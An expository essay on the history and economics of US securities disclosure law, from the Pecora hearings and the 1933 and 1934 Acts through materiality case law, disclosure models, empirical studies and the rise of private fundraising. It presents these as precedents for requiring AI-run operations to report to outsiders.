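# Securities disclosure and accounting standards as precedents for making AI-run operations visible to outsiders

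## How companies came to be made to publish audited accounts

Securities disclosure law requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish specified information about themselves. In the United States, its basis is the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. A covered company must prepare its accounts by common standards, pay an independent accountant to examine them, and file them where anyone can read them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), runs the system.

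The problem that led to these laws also exists outside the stock market. People who depend on an organization usually cannot see inside it. Investors had this problem with railways and later with industrial companies. Customers and regulators now have it with AI-run operations, meaning businesses or public functions in which AI systems make most of the decisions or do most of the work. Securities law has required private organizations to report on themselves for more than ninety years, and anyone considering a similar duty for AI-run operations can learn from that record.

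Such a duty is meant to produce *legibility*, which means that outsiders can use standard records to find out and check what an organization does. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the word in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about governments trying to get a view of their own populations. His later essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives an example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call one road the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, a name that people in several nearby towns use for different roads. These names work for residents but not for an ambulance dispatcher, and on the state's maps the road is Route 77. A company's private ledgers are like the local names in that they serve the people who run the company but are little use to a stranger comparing fifty companies.

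Two of Scott's warnings also apply to company accounts. First, an outsider without independent records has to rely on a "local tracker" for explanations, and the tracker can mislead him. Shareholders rely on management in the same way. Second, people adapt to whatever officials measure. When France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for more than a century.

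### What investors could see before 1933

No general federal law required American companies to report to their shareholders. Companies did promise to publish accounts in their listing agreements with the New York Stock Exchange, but Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, judge the efforts of both the exchange and the states ineffective because companies could easily avoid them. In July 1933 the exchange began to require audited statements, but only from newly listed companies. Many companies published some figures voluntarily, though some of these reported profit without sales, so readers couldn't tell how much business had produced the profit.

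Kansas passed the first "blue sky" law in 1911, and most states followed. The laws were named for promoters who would supposedly sell building lots in the blue sky. Many provided for merit review, in which an official could forbid the sale of an offering he thought unfair or unsound. As Binz and Graham explain, a company that disliked one state's treatment could move its legal home to another, and the states competed for the business.

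Britain had regulated company disclosure for longer. Parliament first made companies appoint auditors and register their prospectuses, the documents that set out an offering for buyers, in 1844. That was just before the biggest railway mania peaked, so the chronology is less tidy than in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), which describes the modern prospectus as a correction to the railway manias of the nineteenth century. Parliament dropped the compulsory audit in 1856 and brought it back in 1900. By the late 1920s British company law prescribed what a prospectus had to contain and made directors liable for letting false statements into it. The annual audit, however, covered only the balance sheet, which shows what a company owns and owes on one day, and not the income account, which shows what it earned over the year.

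That gap bothered William Z. Ripley, a Harvard economist and the best-known American critic of company accounts. In 1926 Time reported on a magazine article in which he scolded corporations for doing business "in the twilight" and wanted them to publish their incomes, the state of their property and their inventories. In *Main Street and Wall Street* (1927), he complained that American auditors were subservient to the managements they examined. Shareholders voted each year to approve everything the directors had done, knowing only what the directors had chosen to release, which Ripley likened to signing a blank check. He wanted a standing committee of shareholders to name the auditor, or else a federal agency to supervise accounts as examiners already supervised national banks. But he thought managements in highly competitive industries might need some protection from full disclosure.

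### The crash, the hearings and the two Acts

Share prices began to fall in September 1929. Investors lost $9 billion on October 24, and the market had lost some $26 billion by November, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. The Senate opened the committee's inquiry in March 1932. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, an early witness, New York Stock Exchange president Richard Whitney, told the senators that the Exchange was "a perfect institution". Bankers refused to hand over records, and the committee made little progress for eleven months.

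In January 1933 the Senate committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, who subpoenaed and read the records. His most damaging case was National City Bank, the second largest in the country. The bank had lent money to Cuban sugar interests, and by 1927 the loans were in default. It then issued $50 million of stock and, without telling the investors, passed the money to an affiliate that used it to buy into the Cuban sugar industry. Charles Mitchell, the bank's chairman, admitted under questioning that the loans had been bad, and soon resigned. A statement of where the money was going would have told buyers all this before they paid. Instead, the public learned of it years later, and only because the committee had the power to compel the bank to produce its records.

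On March 29, 1933, while the hearings were on the front pages, Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, asked for a law requiring full information to accompany every new issue sold across state lines. He added "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that the buyer should beware. In *White House Statement on Securities Legislation*, released the same day, Roosevelt (1933) said that an issuer would have to file true information before the sale or face a criminal penalty.

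Congress considered two bills. Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote the first, which Time's *National Affairs* described as patterned largely on Britain's Companies Act. It went further than requiring disclosure. Platt (2024) recounts in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* that the Senate approved a proposal that would have let the government decide which companies could issue securities, based on the merits of the enterprise. James Landis, a young law professor, helped draft a rival bill that required companies to disclose and left investors to judge the merits. Congress chose the rival bill, and Roosevelt signed it in May.

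There were several reasons to favor disclosure, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Roosevelt's message ruled out anything that the public might take for a federal guarantee of a security's value, and an official who approved an offering on its merits would have come close to giving one. Roosevelt also wanted to interfere as little as possible with honest business. Louis Brandeis, by 1933 a Supreme Court justice, had argued since before the First World War that publicity would discipline bankers if it reached the buyer. In *Real Disclosure*, he wrote that filing a statement with officials was not enough. He compared it to a food law under which manufacturers deposited their ingredients with a government department instead of printing them on the label. Limited staff would also have been a reason against merit review, since the FTC division that first ran the Act started with about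 a dozen employees, who had trouble just reading what companies sent in.

The 1933 Act governed disclosure when securities were sold, and the Securities Exchange Act, which Roosevelt signed on June 6, 1934, extended it to the period afterward. The new law set up the SEC, moved the FTC's new duties there, and required every company on a national exchange to file audited balance sheets and income statements. Scholars still argue about how badly investors had needed this. In its 1933 report, the House committee blamed the flood of worthless securities on promises of easy wealth that came with few essential facts. The law professor Paul Mahoney calls the idea that earlier disclosure was inadequate "demonstrably wrong." *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* sets out to answer him, and Binz and Graham find that earnings announcements moved share prices more after 1934 than before.

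### From a sale to a public report

Suppose a company delivers $2 million of machinery on December 20 and the customer will pay in March. A bookkeeper enters the sale twice, once as revenue and once as a debt the customer owes. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standards American companies use to prepare their accounts, require companies to record revenue in the period when the customer gains control of the goods, so the sale counts this year although no cash has arrived. Management combines thousands of such entries into a balance sheet, an income statement and a statement of cash flows, and writes a commentary on them. Management is responsible for the statements, and an independent accounting firm audits them. The auditor might, for example, write to the customer to check that the $2 million debt is real. It then gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on the statements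 as a whole. The company files the statements, commentary and audit opinion with the SEC, which posts them in a free public database.

An FTC official named Baldwin Bane did more than Congress to shape how the government reviewed companies' disclosures. Under the 1933 Act a registration statement, the document a company must file before selling securities, took effect automatically after twenty days unless the agency began formal proceedings over a material misstatement. Congress expected only a cursory review. In July 1933 dozens of statements arrived at once (accounts of the number run from 24 to more than 100), and Bane's staff found every one materially deficient. They recommended formal proceedings against all the companies. Bane instead sent letters listing the faults and inviting the companies to correct them, with formal action as the unspoken alternative. Platt shows that this quickly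 became how the system worked in practice. By 1941 about four-fifths of filings drew such a letter, and from 1946 to 1951 fewer than 4% of the statements that took effect had not received one. The letters worked partly because the companies' own lawyers and accountants stopped opposing the agency and did much of the correcting. In Platt's view, the drawbacks were that staff and elite professionals worked out important rules behind closed doors, and that the public came to suspect the government of approving securities after all. SEC staff still review filings and send comment letters.

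Liability comes last, and it gives everyone earlier in the process a reason to take care. Section 11 of the 1933 Act imposes liability for misstatements in a registration statement. In *The Securities Act of 1933*, a speech to accountants that October, Landis (1933) listed those a buyer could sue: the company, its directors whether or not they had signed the statement, its chief officers, experts such as accountants, and the underwriters, the firms that bring the issue to market. All but the company can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care.

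Four forms carry most of what a company tells the public.

| Form | When the company files it | What it contains | Accountant's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Before it sells securities to the public | The prospectus: the business, its risks, the use of the money, the accounts | Audit of the annual accounts |
| 10-K | Once a year, 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Full accounts, risks, management's commentary | Audit |
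| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters, within 40 or 45 days | Shorter interim accounts and an update | Review |
| 8-K | Usually within four business days of a listed event | Notice of, say, a bankruptcy, a new auditor or a chief executive's departure | Usually none |

A review is less thorough than an audit. The accountant asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line, but does little testing of the evidence behind them. An S-1 can be very long. Chakravorti puts the one the AI company Anthropic filed in 2026 at 240,000 words, about 30% of them on risks.

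In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, using a new Form 10-S (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Companies that chose this option would file one interim report a year instead of three (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*, 2026). An accountant would still review the interim figures but would not have to audit them (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). The change appears to have still been only a proposal in late November (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

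### Why the accounting standard matters

The 1933 Act opens with a promise of "full and fair disclosure", and Sanders observed in *Accounting Aspects of the Securities Act* that this promise leads directly to accounting. Honest bookkeeping is not enough to fulfill it, as a small example shows.

A company has revenue of 100 and costs of 95, so its profit is 5. Of those costs, 20 went on something that might bring benefits for years, such as developing a product. If management records the 20 as an asset and writes it off over ten years, at 2 a year, this year's costs fall to 77 (75 plus 2) and profit rises to 23. Reported profit has more than quadrupled, although the company has sold the same goods and paid out the same cash.

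The difference in profit gradually disappears. If the company spends the same amounts every year and accounts for them the same way, next year's write-off is 4 and profit is 21, then 19, and so on until the tenth year, when the write-offs reach 20 and profit is 5 again. By then the balance sheet carries an asset of 90, equal to the extra profit the company has reported over those years, and that asset is worthless if the product turns out to be worthless.

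Both treatments can be honest. Spreading the cost over several years is right for a factory, deducting it all at once is right for the electricity bill, and much business spending falls somewhere between. Without a standard, each management would pick the treatment that suited it, and a reader could not tell a company that earned 23 from one that earned 5. Landis, who admitted that accounting was a "heathenish mystery" to him, told his audience that most of accounting might be opinion, but that he had yet to see anyone offer an investor a balance sheet and explain that its items were opinions.

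### What counts as material

Companies cannot publish everything they know, and punishing every mistake would not be sensible, so American securities law uses *materiality* to decide which omissions and errors matter. Landis gave an early version of this test in 1933. He said that misspelling a director's name could not matter, but that a misstatement was material if it led people to believe a security had value that it did not have.

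The modern test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries owned about a third of TSC Industries and proposed to acquire the rest. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the papers sent to shareholders before the vote left out facts about how much influence National already had. The Supreme Court held that a missing fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would, with substantial likelihood, give it weight when voting, which means that it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had asked whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The justices thought this standard too low because managements, fearing liability, would bury shareholders in trivia.

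That test is hard to apply to events that may never happen. In 1977 and 1978 Basic Incorporated, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and investors who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. It refused to treat merger talks as material only once the parties had agreed on a price.

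If a company has 25 million shares trading at $20, and a buyer is discussing an offer of $30 a share with one chance in ten of success, the expected gain is $1 a share, or 5% of the price. Most investors would want to know about the talks. If the same company also has a nine in ten chance of losing a $100,000 claim, the expected loss is $90,000, or about a third of a cent a share, and hardly anyone would care. So the unlikely event is the material one. Judges do not actually do this calculation, and the Court named no percentage at which a fact becomes material. The answer depends on the company and on what else investors already know.

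A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is important. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and that duty usually comes from the disclosure forms. Landis gave an audience of accountants the example of directors who know of a rival manufacturing process, reasonably think it harmless and leave it out of the registration statement. A few years later, the rival ruins the company. The directors would owe the investors nothing, he said, because no item on the 1933 form required a description of the company's competitors. Today's Form S-1 does have such an item.

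## Deciding whether companies must be compelled to report

Some economists doubt that companies need to be required by law to report to investors. Investors can assume the worst about a company that reports nothing and offer less for its shares. If they do, sound companies will publish their figures voluntarily, and weaker ones will have to follow.

### The argument that companies will report anyway

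Suppose company values run evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own value and can prove it at no cost, while investors know only the range. If every company stays silent, investors will pay the average, 50, for any of them. A company worth 80 can gain 30 by publishing its value, and every company worth more than 50 has a reason to do the same. Once those companies have published, investors know that the silent ones are worth between 0 and 50, so they pay 25 for each. Now the companies worth between 25 and 50 want to publish, which lowers the price of the rest to 12.5. This continues until every company worth more than nothing has a reason to publish. Economists call the process *unraveling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

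In practice accounts cost money to prepare, and competitors can read them. Let publishing cost a company *c*, and let *t* be the value at which a company does equally well either way. The silent companies then lie between 0 and *t*, so investors pay *t*/2 for each. A company worth *t* that publishes keeps *t* − *c*. Setting the two equal gives

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

Companies worth less than 2*c* don't publish. If publishing costs 10, the threshold is 20. A company worth 18 would keep only 8 after publishing but gets 10 if it stays silent, so it doesn't publish. A company worth 30 would keep 20, so it does. If the cost reaches 50, no company publishes.

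Investors do not overpay on average in this model, because the companies that do not publish sell for 10, which is their average value. A law that made them all publish would cost each of them 10, and its only other effect would be to raise the price of the better ones and lower the price of the worse ones.

The argument depends on three strong assumptions. Investors must be able to trust what a company publishes, they must know that a silent company has information to disclose, and the managers who decide whether to disclose it must want a high share price. The law professor John Coffee attacked the last assumption in 1984, pointing out that managers' interests can differ sharply from shareholders', for instance when the managers want to buy the company themselves.

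Unraveling was incomplete on the New York Stock Exchange. In Binz and Graham's sample, 35% of companies did not report their sales in 1930, and 40% did not in 1934. The companies that withheld sales figures tended to be older, smaller and more profitable, so they don't seem to have been hiding bad results. A profitable company may have more to lose if rivals learn its margins, so this pattern fits the version of the model in which disclosure has a cost. But companies with conflicts over control, such as those run by a voting trust, also tended to withhold sales figures, and the people in charge of them may have had their own reasons for doing so.

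### What a law could add

One reason for compulsion is that much of the benefit of a company's report goes to people who did not pay for it. A retailer's profit margin, for example, helps investors judge other retailers and their managers. Suppose a report costs a company 10, brings it 8 in a better share price, and is worth 1 each to investors in five competitors. The report is worth 13 in all, but the company will not publish it because it would lose 2. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, a survey of the evidence, point out that such spillovers could be small for any one company and still large in total. Coffee argued similarly that because analysts cannot stop others from using the facts they find about a company, investors get too little research, and much of what they do get is duplicated.

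A law can also impose a common format. In 1969 the SEC proposed requiring companies with several lines of business to report results for each line. Critics replied that more and more companies were already doing so by choice, but the SEC went ahead. Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, said that of 70 sampled companies that gave the breakdown in their annual filing, only 45 also gave one in their report to shareholders, and only 33 of those resembled the one in the filing. He added that while reporting was voluntary, the companies that did it risked a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

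Voluntary reporting can also lack credibility. A company that publishes by choice in good years can stop in a bad one, and investors may discount its figures if nobody punishes false ones. Lawsuits are a limited remedy because a shareholder who sues bears the cost while the others share the benefit, and because it is hard to prove afterward that a particular misstatement caused a loss. A legal standard at least settles in advance what a company must report and when.

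*Essays on Mandatory Disclosure and Enforcement* (2019) gives a less familiar reason to compel reporting, which holds even if companies can prove everything they publish. Suppose one company in ten has suffered a serious loss. If investors treat silence as bad news, the other nine may all pay to prove they have had no such loss. If the law requires only the company with the loss to report, investors can treat silence as good news, and the other nine no longer need to pay for proof.

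### Stigler's test of new issues

None of these arguments shows how large the benefits are. The economist George Stigler made the first serious attempt to measure them in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), which examined how buyers of new industrial shares had fared before and after the SEC was created. He compared each share's later price with its offering price, adjusted for overall market movements, for issues above $2.5 million from 1923 to 1928 and issues above $5 million from 1949 to 1955.

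After one year, the average common stock from the 1920s stood at 81.9% of its offering price, adjusted for market movements, and the average one from the later period at 81.6%. After three years the later issues had done better, at 72.6% against 56.2%, but Stigler attributed this mainly to the many companies that had sold shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He doubted that the SEC had saved buyers of new issues "one dollar" after the costs of regulation, and guessed that registration might cost as much as 5% of an issue's value.

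Stigler later acknowledged errors in his figures. The law professor Joel Seligman recounts that the critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later issues did better than the earlier ones in all five years after sale. Stigler's recalculation put the later issues ahead in four of the five years, though some of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Seligman also objects that Stigler left out dividends and did not match shares by how strongly they moved with the market. Including dividends may not help Seligman's case, because Stigler found in a small sample that they made up a larger part of the return in the 1920s.

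The spread of results is more interesting than the average. The standard deviation after one year, which measures how widely the shares' results varied, fell from 43.7 to 23.9. Friend and Herman thought disclosure should have this effect, since buyers who know more at the start get fewer surprises later. Stigler thought the SEC had mostly kept new companies out. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues in 1923–27 but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Both explanations could be true, and Stigler's data cannot separate them.

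Stigler's "before" period is also a problem, because several states already required most of the 1933 Act's items by 1920, as Hilke, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, shows in *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (1984). Companies that refused could not sell securities in those states. On Hilke's account, Stigler compared two periods of compulsory disclosure, so he could not have learned what happens without it. But state enforcement was weak, so Stigler may have come closer to testing the effect of adding a federal enforcer.

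### Benston and the companies that hid their sales

In a 1973 study, George Benston, an economist at the University of Rochester, instead compared the 62% of New York Stock Exchange companies that had already been publishing their sales before the 1934 Act with the 38% that had not. The Act applied to both groups. If the newly compelled figures were valuable, the returns or risk of the second group's shares should have changed more. Benston found no significant difference. He also searched the literature and found little evidence of fraudulent accounts before the Act.

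Sommer's speech was partly a reply to Benston. He did not accept that voluntary disclosure had been adequate when 38% of listed companies withheld their sales and 54% withheld their cost of goods sold. He also said that nobody can count the frauds the law prevented. Seligman searched the historical record himself and found much more fraud before the Acts than after them. Binz and Graham observe that some conduct now considered misconduct, such as insider trading, was not illegal at the time, so writers of the period would not have called it fraud.

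Friend and Randolph Westerfield raised another objection that may be more serious. All 193 companies that Benston classed as not disclosing sales had published their net income and balance sheets. His two groups therefore differed on one item, sales, so he could say little about the overall quality of their accounts.

### Filings and earnings announcements

Benston had also found that share prices moved little around the dates when companies filed their annual reports. Sommer thought this proved nothing, because investors learn a company's earnings weeks before the filing. He argued that companies are more careful about the earlier announcement because they could be held liable for the filing that follows.

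Two later studies bear on that exchange. Mahoney and Mei (2006), in *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets*, examined the first documents that New York Stock Exchange companies filed under the new Acts, between 1933 and 1935. Using daily data on prices, trading volume and the gap between buying and selling quotes, they found almost no sign that investors learned anything new from the filings. Investors did react to the same companies' earnings announcements. Mahoney and Mei say the additional material in the filings was mainly about managers' pay and who owned the company. These companies already had to follow the exchange's own disclosure rules, so the finding is about what the law added to those rules.

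Binz and Graham looked at the announcements instead. They collected dates from the *Wall Street Journal* for 1930 to 1938 and measured share returns over the three days around each one. Their main measure is the *earnings response coefficient*, which is how far a share price moves for a given change in earnings. In an invented example, a company announces that its earnings have risen by an amount equal to 3% of its assets. If the coefficient is 0.2, the share price rises 0.6%; if it is 0.4, the price rises 1.2%. A larger coefficient suggests that investors trust the earnings figure more or consider it a better guide to the future.

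After the Act, the coefficient rose more for companies that had withheld their sales figures than for those that had not. The rise came at once and then held steady, but companies began reporting sales only gradually. In 1935, 31% of the sample still withheld them, and in 1938, 6% did. The reporting of sales therefore cannot fully explain the rise. The rise was also larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively, which fits Sommer's view that the legal threat behind a filing improves the announcement a company makes before it.

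Zhao, Li and Xu (2026), in *Does Securities Regulation Matter*, addressed the objection to Benston's groups by scoring companies on many features of their pre-Act accounts. They compared the worst tenth with the best tenth, just over fifty companies in each. Between 1932 and 1936, company-specific share-price volatility fell about 10% more in the worst group, and that group's shares also became easier to trade. The result is rather fragile. It lost statistical significance when they compared the worst and best fifths, and they found no significant difference when they grouped companies by sales disclosure alone, as Benston had.

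### The 1964 extension

In 1964 Congress extended the 1934 Act's duties to larger companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange ("over the counter"). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, built price records for 1,196 over-the-counter companies from old issues of *Barron's* and other publications. Some of these companies had to begin registering, publishing audited accounts, sending shareholders detailed papers before votes and reporting insiders' trades. Others already did the first two. Companies on the main exchanges had done all four since the 1930s, so the 1964 law changed nothing for them, and researchers could use them as the unaffected comparison group they lacked for the 1930s.

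The most affected companies earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what market movements would predict) of about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From January 1963, when Congress was about to take up the law, to November 1965, when investors knew who was complying, their abnormal returns were between 11.5% and 22.1% compared with similar exchange-listed companies. As a check, Greenstone and colleagues ran the same comparison for the following thirteen months, when almost no news about the law came out, and found no abnormal returns distinguishable from zero.

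The larger figure is less certain than the 3.5% because it is statistically clear only after adjustments for company size and other traits associated with higher returns. In the raw data, the affected companies also did better than the listed ones over the long window, but the difference could have been due to chance. The 3.5% does not depend on those adjustments, and a single piece of market news is unlikely to explain it because compliance dates differed from company to company.

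Robert Battalio and two colleagues challenged these findings in 2011. They reasoned that if the law had made over-the-counter companies more valuable, investors should have reacted less favorably afterward when such a company announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. They found no significant change in the reaction, and also found that the dealers' association had already required most of these companies to send certified accounts to shareholders every year. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the law could still have mattered if the SEC was stricter, and they call for evidence that does not rely on stock returns.

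### What share prices leave out

The studies differ partly because the companies had different reporting practices before the laws took effect. Of the listed companies that published accounts before 1934, 92% already had them audited, so the Act changed less for them than the 1964 law probably did for many companies traded over the counter. The researchers also measured different things. A long-run return combines benefits and costs, so if a law brings a company benefits worth 5 and costs of 5, the return shows no effect. Binz and Graham isolate one benefit, more informative earnings, and say they cannot weigh it against the costs.

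Comparing two groups that both fall under a law also can't detect any effect the law has on both equally. If the 1934 Act raised confidence in every listed company and lifted all their shares by 5%, Benston would still have found no difference between his groups.

A higher share price is not necessarily a gain to society either. Suppose a company's shares would be worth 100 if its managers took only fair pay, but the managers take an extra 10, so the shares sell for 90. A disclosure law stops them, and the price rises by 11%. If the 10 was excess salary, shareholders have gained what managers lost. If the managers spent it on a lavish office that they valued at only 4, society gains the other 6. Greenstone and colleagues found that the affected companies' sales and income grew faster than those of listed companies, which suggests some real improvement, but they could not determine how much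 of the shareholders' gain came from insiders.

Some effects of disclosure rules can't be studied through share prices. Sommer said that securities lawyers often saw clients drop questionable deals with insiders because the company would have to report them. He also described a bond issue planned by the Penn Central railroad company, in which the underwriters' lawyer insisted on full disclosure. The company, which later collapsed, never sold the bonds, so a study of new issues would miss the case.

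Spillovers from one company's report to investors in other companies are even harder to measure. One of the few attempts concerns a 1999 rule that forced small companies quoted on an electronic bulletin board to file with the SEC or leave the board, and many left. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that companies on the board that had already been filing also gained, and their shares became easier to trade. That may be a spillover, but that interpretation depends on whether the small Nasdaq companies used for comparison were a fair match. Zhao and colleagues searched a long record of market volatility for abrupt changes without specifying any dates in advance. The breaks they found fell close to the 1933 and 1934 Acts, but the federal government also overhauled the banks and took the country off the gold standard in those years.

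Leuz and Wysocki concluded in 2015 that evidence on the market-wide effects of mandatory reporting was scarce, even though such effects are the main economic justification for it. Most studies measure effects on individual companies, and researchers rarely have a comparable market without the law to use as a control. Leuz and Wysocki judged that the evidence gave little indication of whether the existing rules were desirable overall.

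## Choosing which companies must report, and keeping them from leaving

American securities law does not require most companies to publish accounts. The requirement depends on how a company raises money and who owns its shares, and its managers have a good deal of control over both.

### Three ways in

A company must report once it lists its shares on an exchange. It must also report if it sells securities to the public under a registration statement, even if no exchange lists them. Greenstone and colleagues trace this second requirement to May 1936, after which companies that sold a large enough issue had to keep reporting. A company that has done neither must still report once it is large and has many shareholders. The number of shareholders can grow when founders and early employees sell their shares.

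Congress added the third route in 1964, initially for companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. After two years the shareholder minimum dropped to 500. The SEC raised the asset threshold several times, reaching $10 million in 1996, but the shareholder minimum stayed at 500 until the JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help young companies raise money. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a company must now register within 120 days of its financial year-end if on that date it has assets above $10 million and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. An accredited investor is someone the law presumes can protect their own interests, which now means having a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000, or $300,000 for a couple (Hunter 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*).

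The old threshold of 500 shareholders pushed some companies to report publicly. Google and Facebook both passed it, partly because they paid staff in shares, and they went public in 2004 and 2012, at about the time they would have had to start reporting anyway. This is less likely to happen now because the JOBS Act quadrupled the threshold and, as Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers* explains, generally left shares that employees receive as pay out of the count.

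The count also understates the number of investors because it covers only shareholders "of record", meaning the names on the company's own register. For most people who own shares through a broker, the register lists the broker instead. A company might have 400 shareholders who hold directly, 10,000 who hold through one broker, and 20 investment funds with 90 investors each. About 12,200 people have money in it, but it has only 421 holders of record (400 individuals, one broker and 20 funds), which is far below the threshold.

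In January 2011, Goldman Sachs planned to let wealthy clients invest in Facebook through a fund that would appear on Facebook's register as a single holder. After heavy press coverage, Goldman restricted the offer to clients outside the United States. An SEC rule requires companies to count the investors behind an arrangement if they know its main purpose is to evade the holder count, but a fund usually has other purposes too.

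### Raising money without a prospectus

Before the 1980s, a fast-growing company often had to go public to raise large sums, so it had little reason to stay below a reporting threshold. Regulators and Congress then made it much easier to raise large sums privately, in three main steps.

In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which gave companies a clear set of conditions for selling securities without registering them. Under its most important provision, now Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, plus up to 35 others, so long as it does not advertise. The JOBS Act later added Rule 506(c), which permits advertising if every buyer is accredited. Because investors don't like to buy what they cannot resell, Rule 144A (1990) lets large institutions trade unregistered securities among themselves.

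The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 is less well known but may have mattered most for young companies. Until then, a private company selling shares in ten states had to comply with ten sets of state securities laws, known as blue sky laws. The Act exempted private companies from those laws, as public companies had long been, the economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa explain in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Why firms stay private longer?* (2019). The Act also let venture capital and private equity funds grow. Previously, a fund with more than 100 investors had to register and follow rules like those for mutual funds. According to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs*, the Act removed that limit for funds whose investors are all "qualified purchasers", meaning individuals with at least $5 million in investments or institutions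 with at least $25 million.

Meanwhile, inflation was widening the pool of buyers, because the $1 million and $200,000 tests date from 1982 and have never been indexed. SEC staff estimated in 2023 that the share of American households qualifying had risen from about 2% to more than 18%.

The number of companies listed in the United States peaked at more than 8,000 in 1996 and had fallen by about half by 2024. From 2009 to 2025, the amount that companies and funds raised each year under Regulation D grew from $588 billion to nearly $2.4 trillion.

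Comparing that last figure with the sums raised in public offerings requires some care. People often conclude from this comparison that the private market is much larger than the public one.

| Route | Amount raised | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Registered: initial public offerings (208) | Over $137 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Registered: later share offerings (557) | Over $111 billion | First half of 2026 |
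| Rule 506(b), excluding pooled funds | $378 billion | 12 months in the SEC staff's fiscal 2025 report |
| Rule 506(c), excluding pooled funds | $24 billion | Same 12 months |
| Rule 506(b), pooled funds | $1.9 trillion | Same 12 months |
| Rule 144A and sales abroad | $1 trillion | Same 12 months |

The first two rows come from the SEC (2026), and the pooled-fund figure comes from freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2026). Most Regulation D money goes to funds, and much of it cannot be counted as capital for private companies because some funds, such as hedge funds, also buy listed shares. Counting both the money a venture fund raises and its investments in startups would count the same dollars twice. Much of the Rule 144A total is bonds, some issued by companies that already report. But the *Staff Report* notes that investment banks prefer to place larger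 companies' securities under a different exemption, so the Regulation D figures miss some private fundraising.

Companies other than funds raised roughly $400 billion under Rule 506 in a year, which is a fairer figure to compare with what companies raised by selling registered shares. Registered share sales raised about $111 billion in the first half of 2025 and about $248 billion in the first half of 2026. So private fundraising was well ahead in 2025, but by much less than the $2.4 trillion suggests, and a few very large offerings can close much of the gap.

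### Why so few companies list

*The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2018) calls the changes of the 1990s "a key driver" of the fall in initial public offerings (IPOs). A later version more cautiously calls the 1996 Act one of a number of factors. Ewens and Farre-Mensa don't think the IPO market is broken. They argue that founders like to keep control, and that investors could once insist on a listing, but founders can now refuse because private money is plentiful.

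The law professor Elisabeth de Fontenay made a related but more worrying argument in 2017. Public companies accepted the duty to report in exchange for the exclusive right to raise money from the public. That becomes a bad deal once private companies can raise as much as they need. Private companies and their investors can also use public companies' accounts and share prices to value private businesses, without publishing anything in return. Economists cite this spillover as a reason to make disclosure compulsory. If enough companies leave the public markets, everyone will have less of this information, including the companies that left.

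In a 2017 study, Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz compared the United States with countries that had similar levels of development and investor protection. They found that by 2012 the United States had over 5,000 fewer listed companies than they would expect from the comparison. A shortage of new listings accounted for 54% of this gap, and an unusually high rate of departures for the other 46%. The departure rate was high mainly because other companies bought so many listed ones. They ruled out the regulations of the early 2000s as the cause of the gap. The number of listed companies began to fall in 1997, five years before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which many executives blame.

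In 2013, Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu also cited acquisitions to explain why fewer companies were going public. An average of 310 companies a year went public from 1980 to 2000, compared with 99 a year afterward, and small companies accounted for a disproportionate part of the drop. Gao and colleagues argued that a small company with a good product increasingly does better by selling itself to a larger one that can get the product to market quickly. They pointed out that small companies that did go public had become less profitable and had given investors poor returns for three decades.

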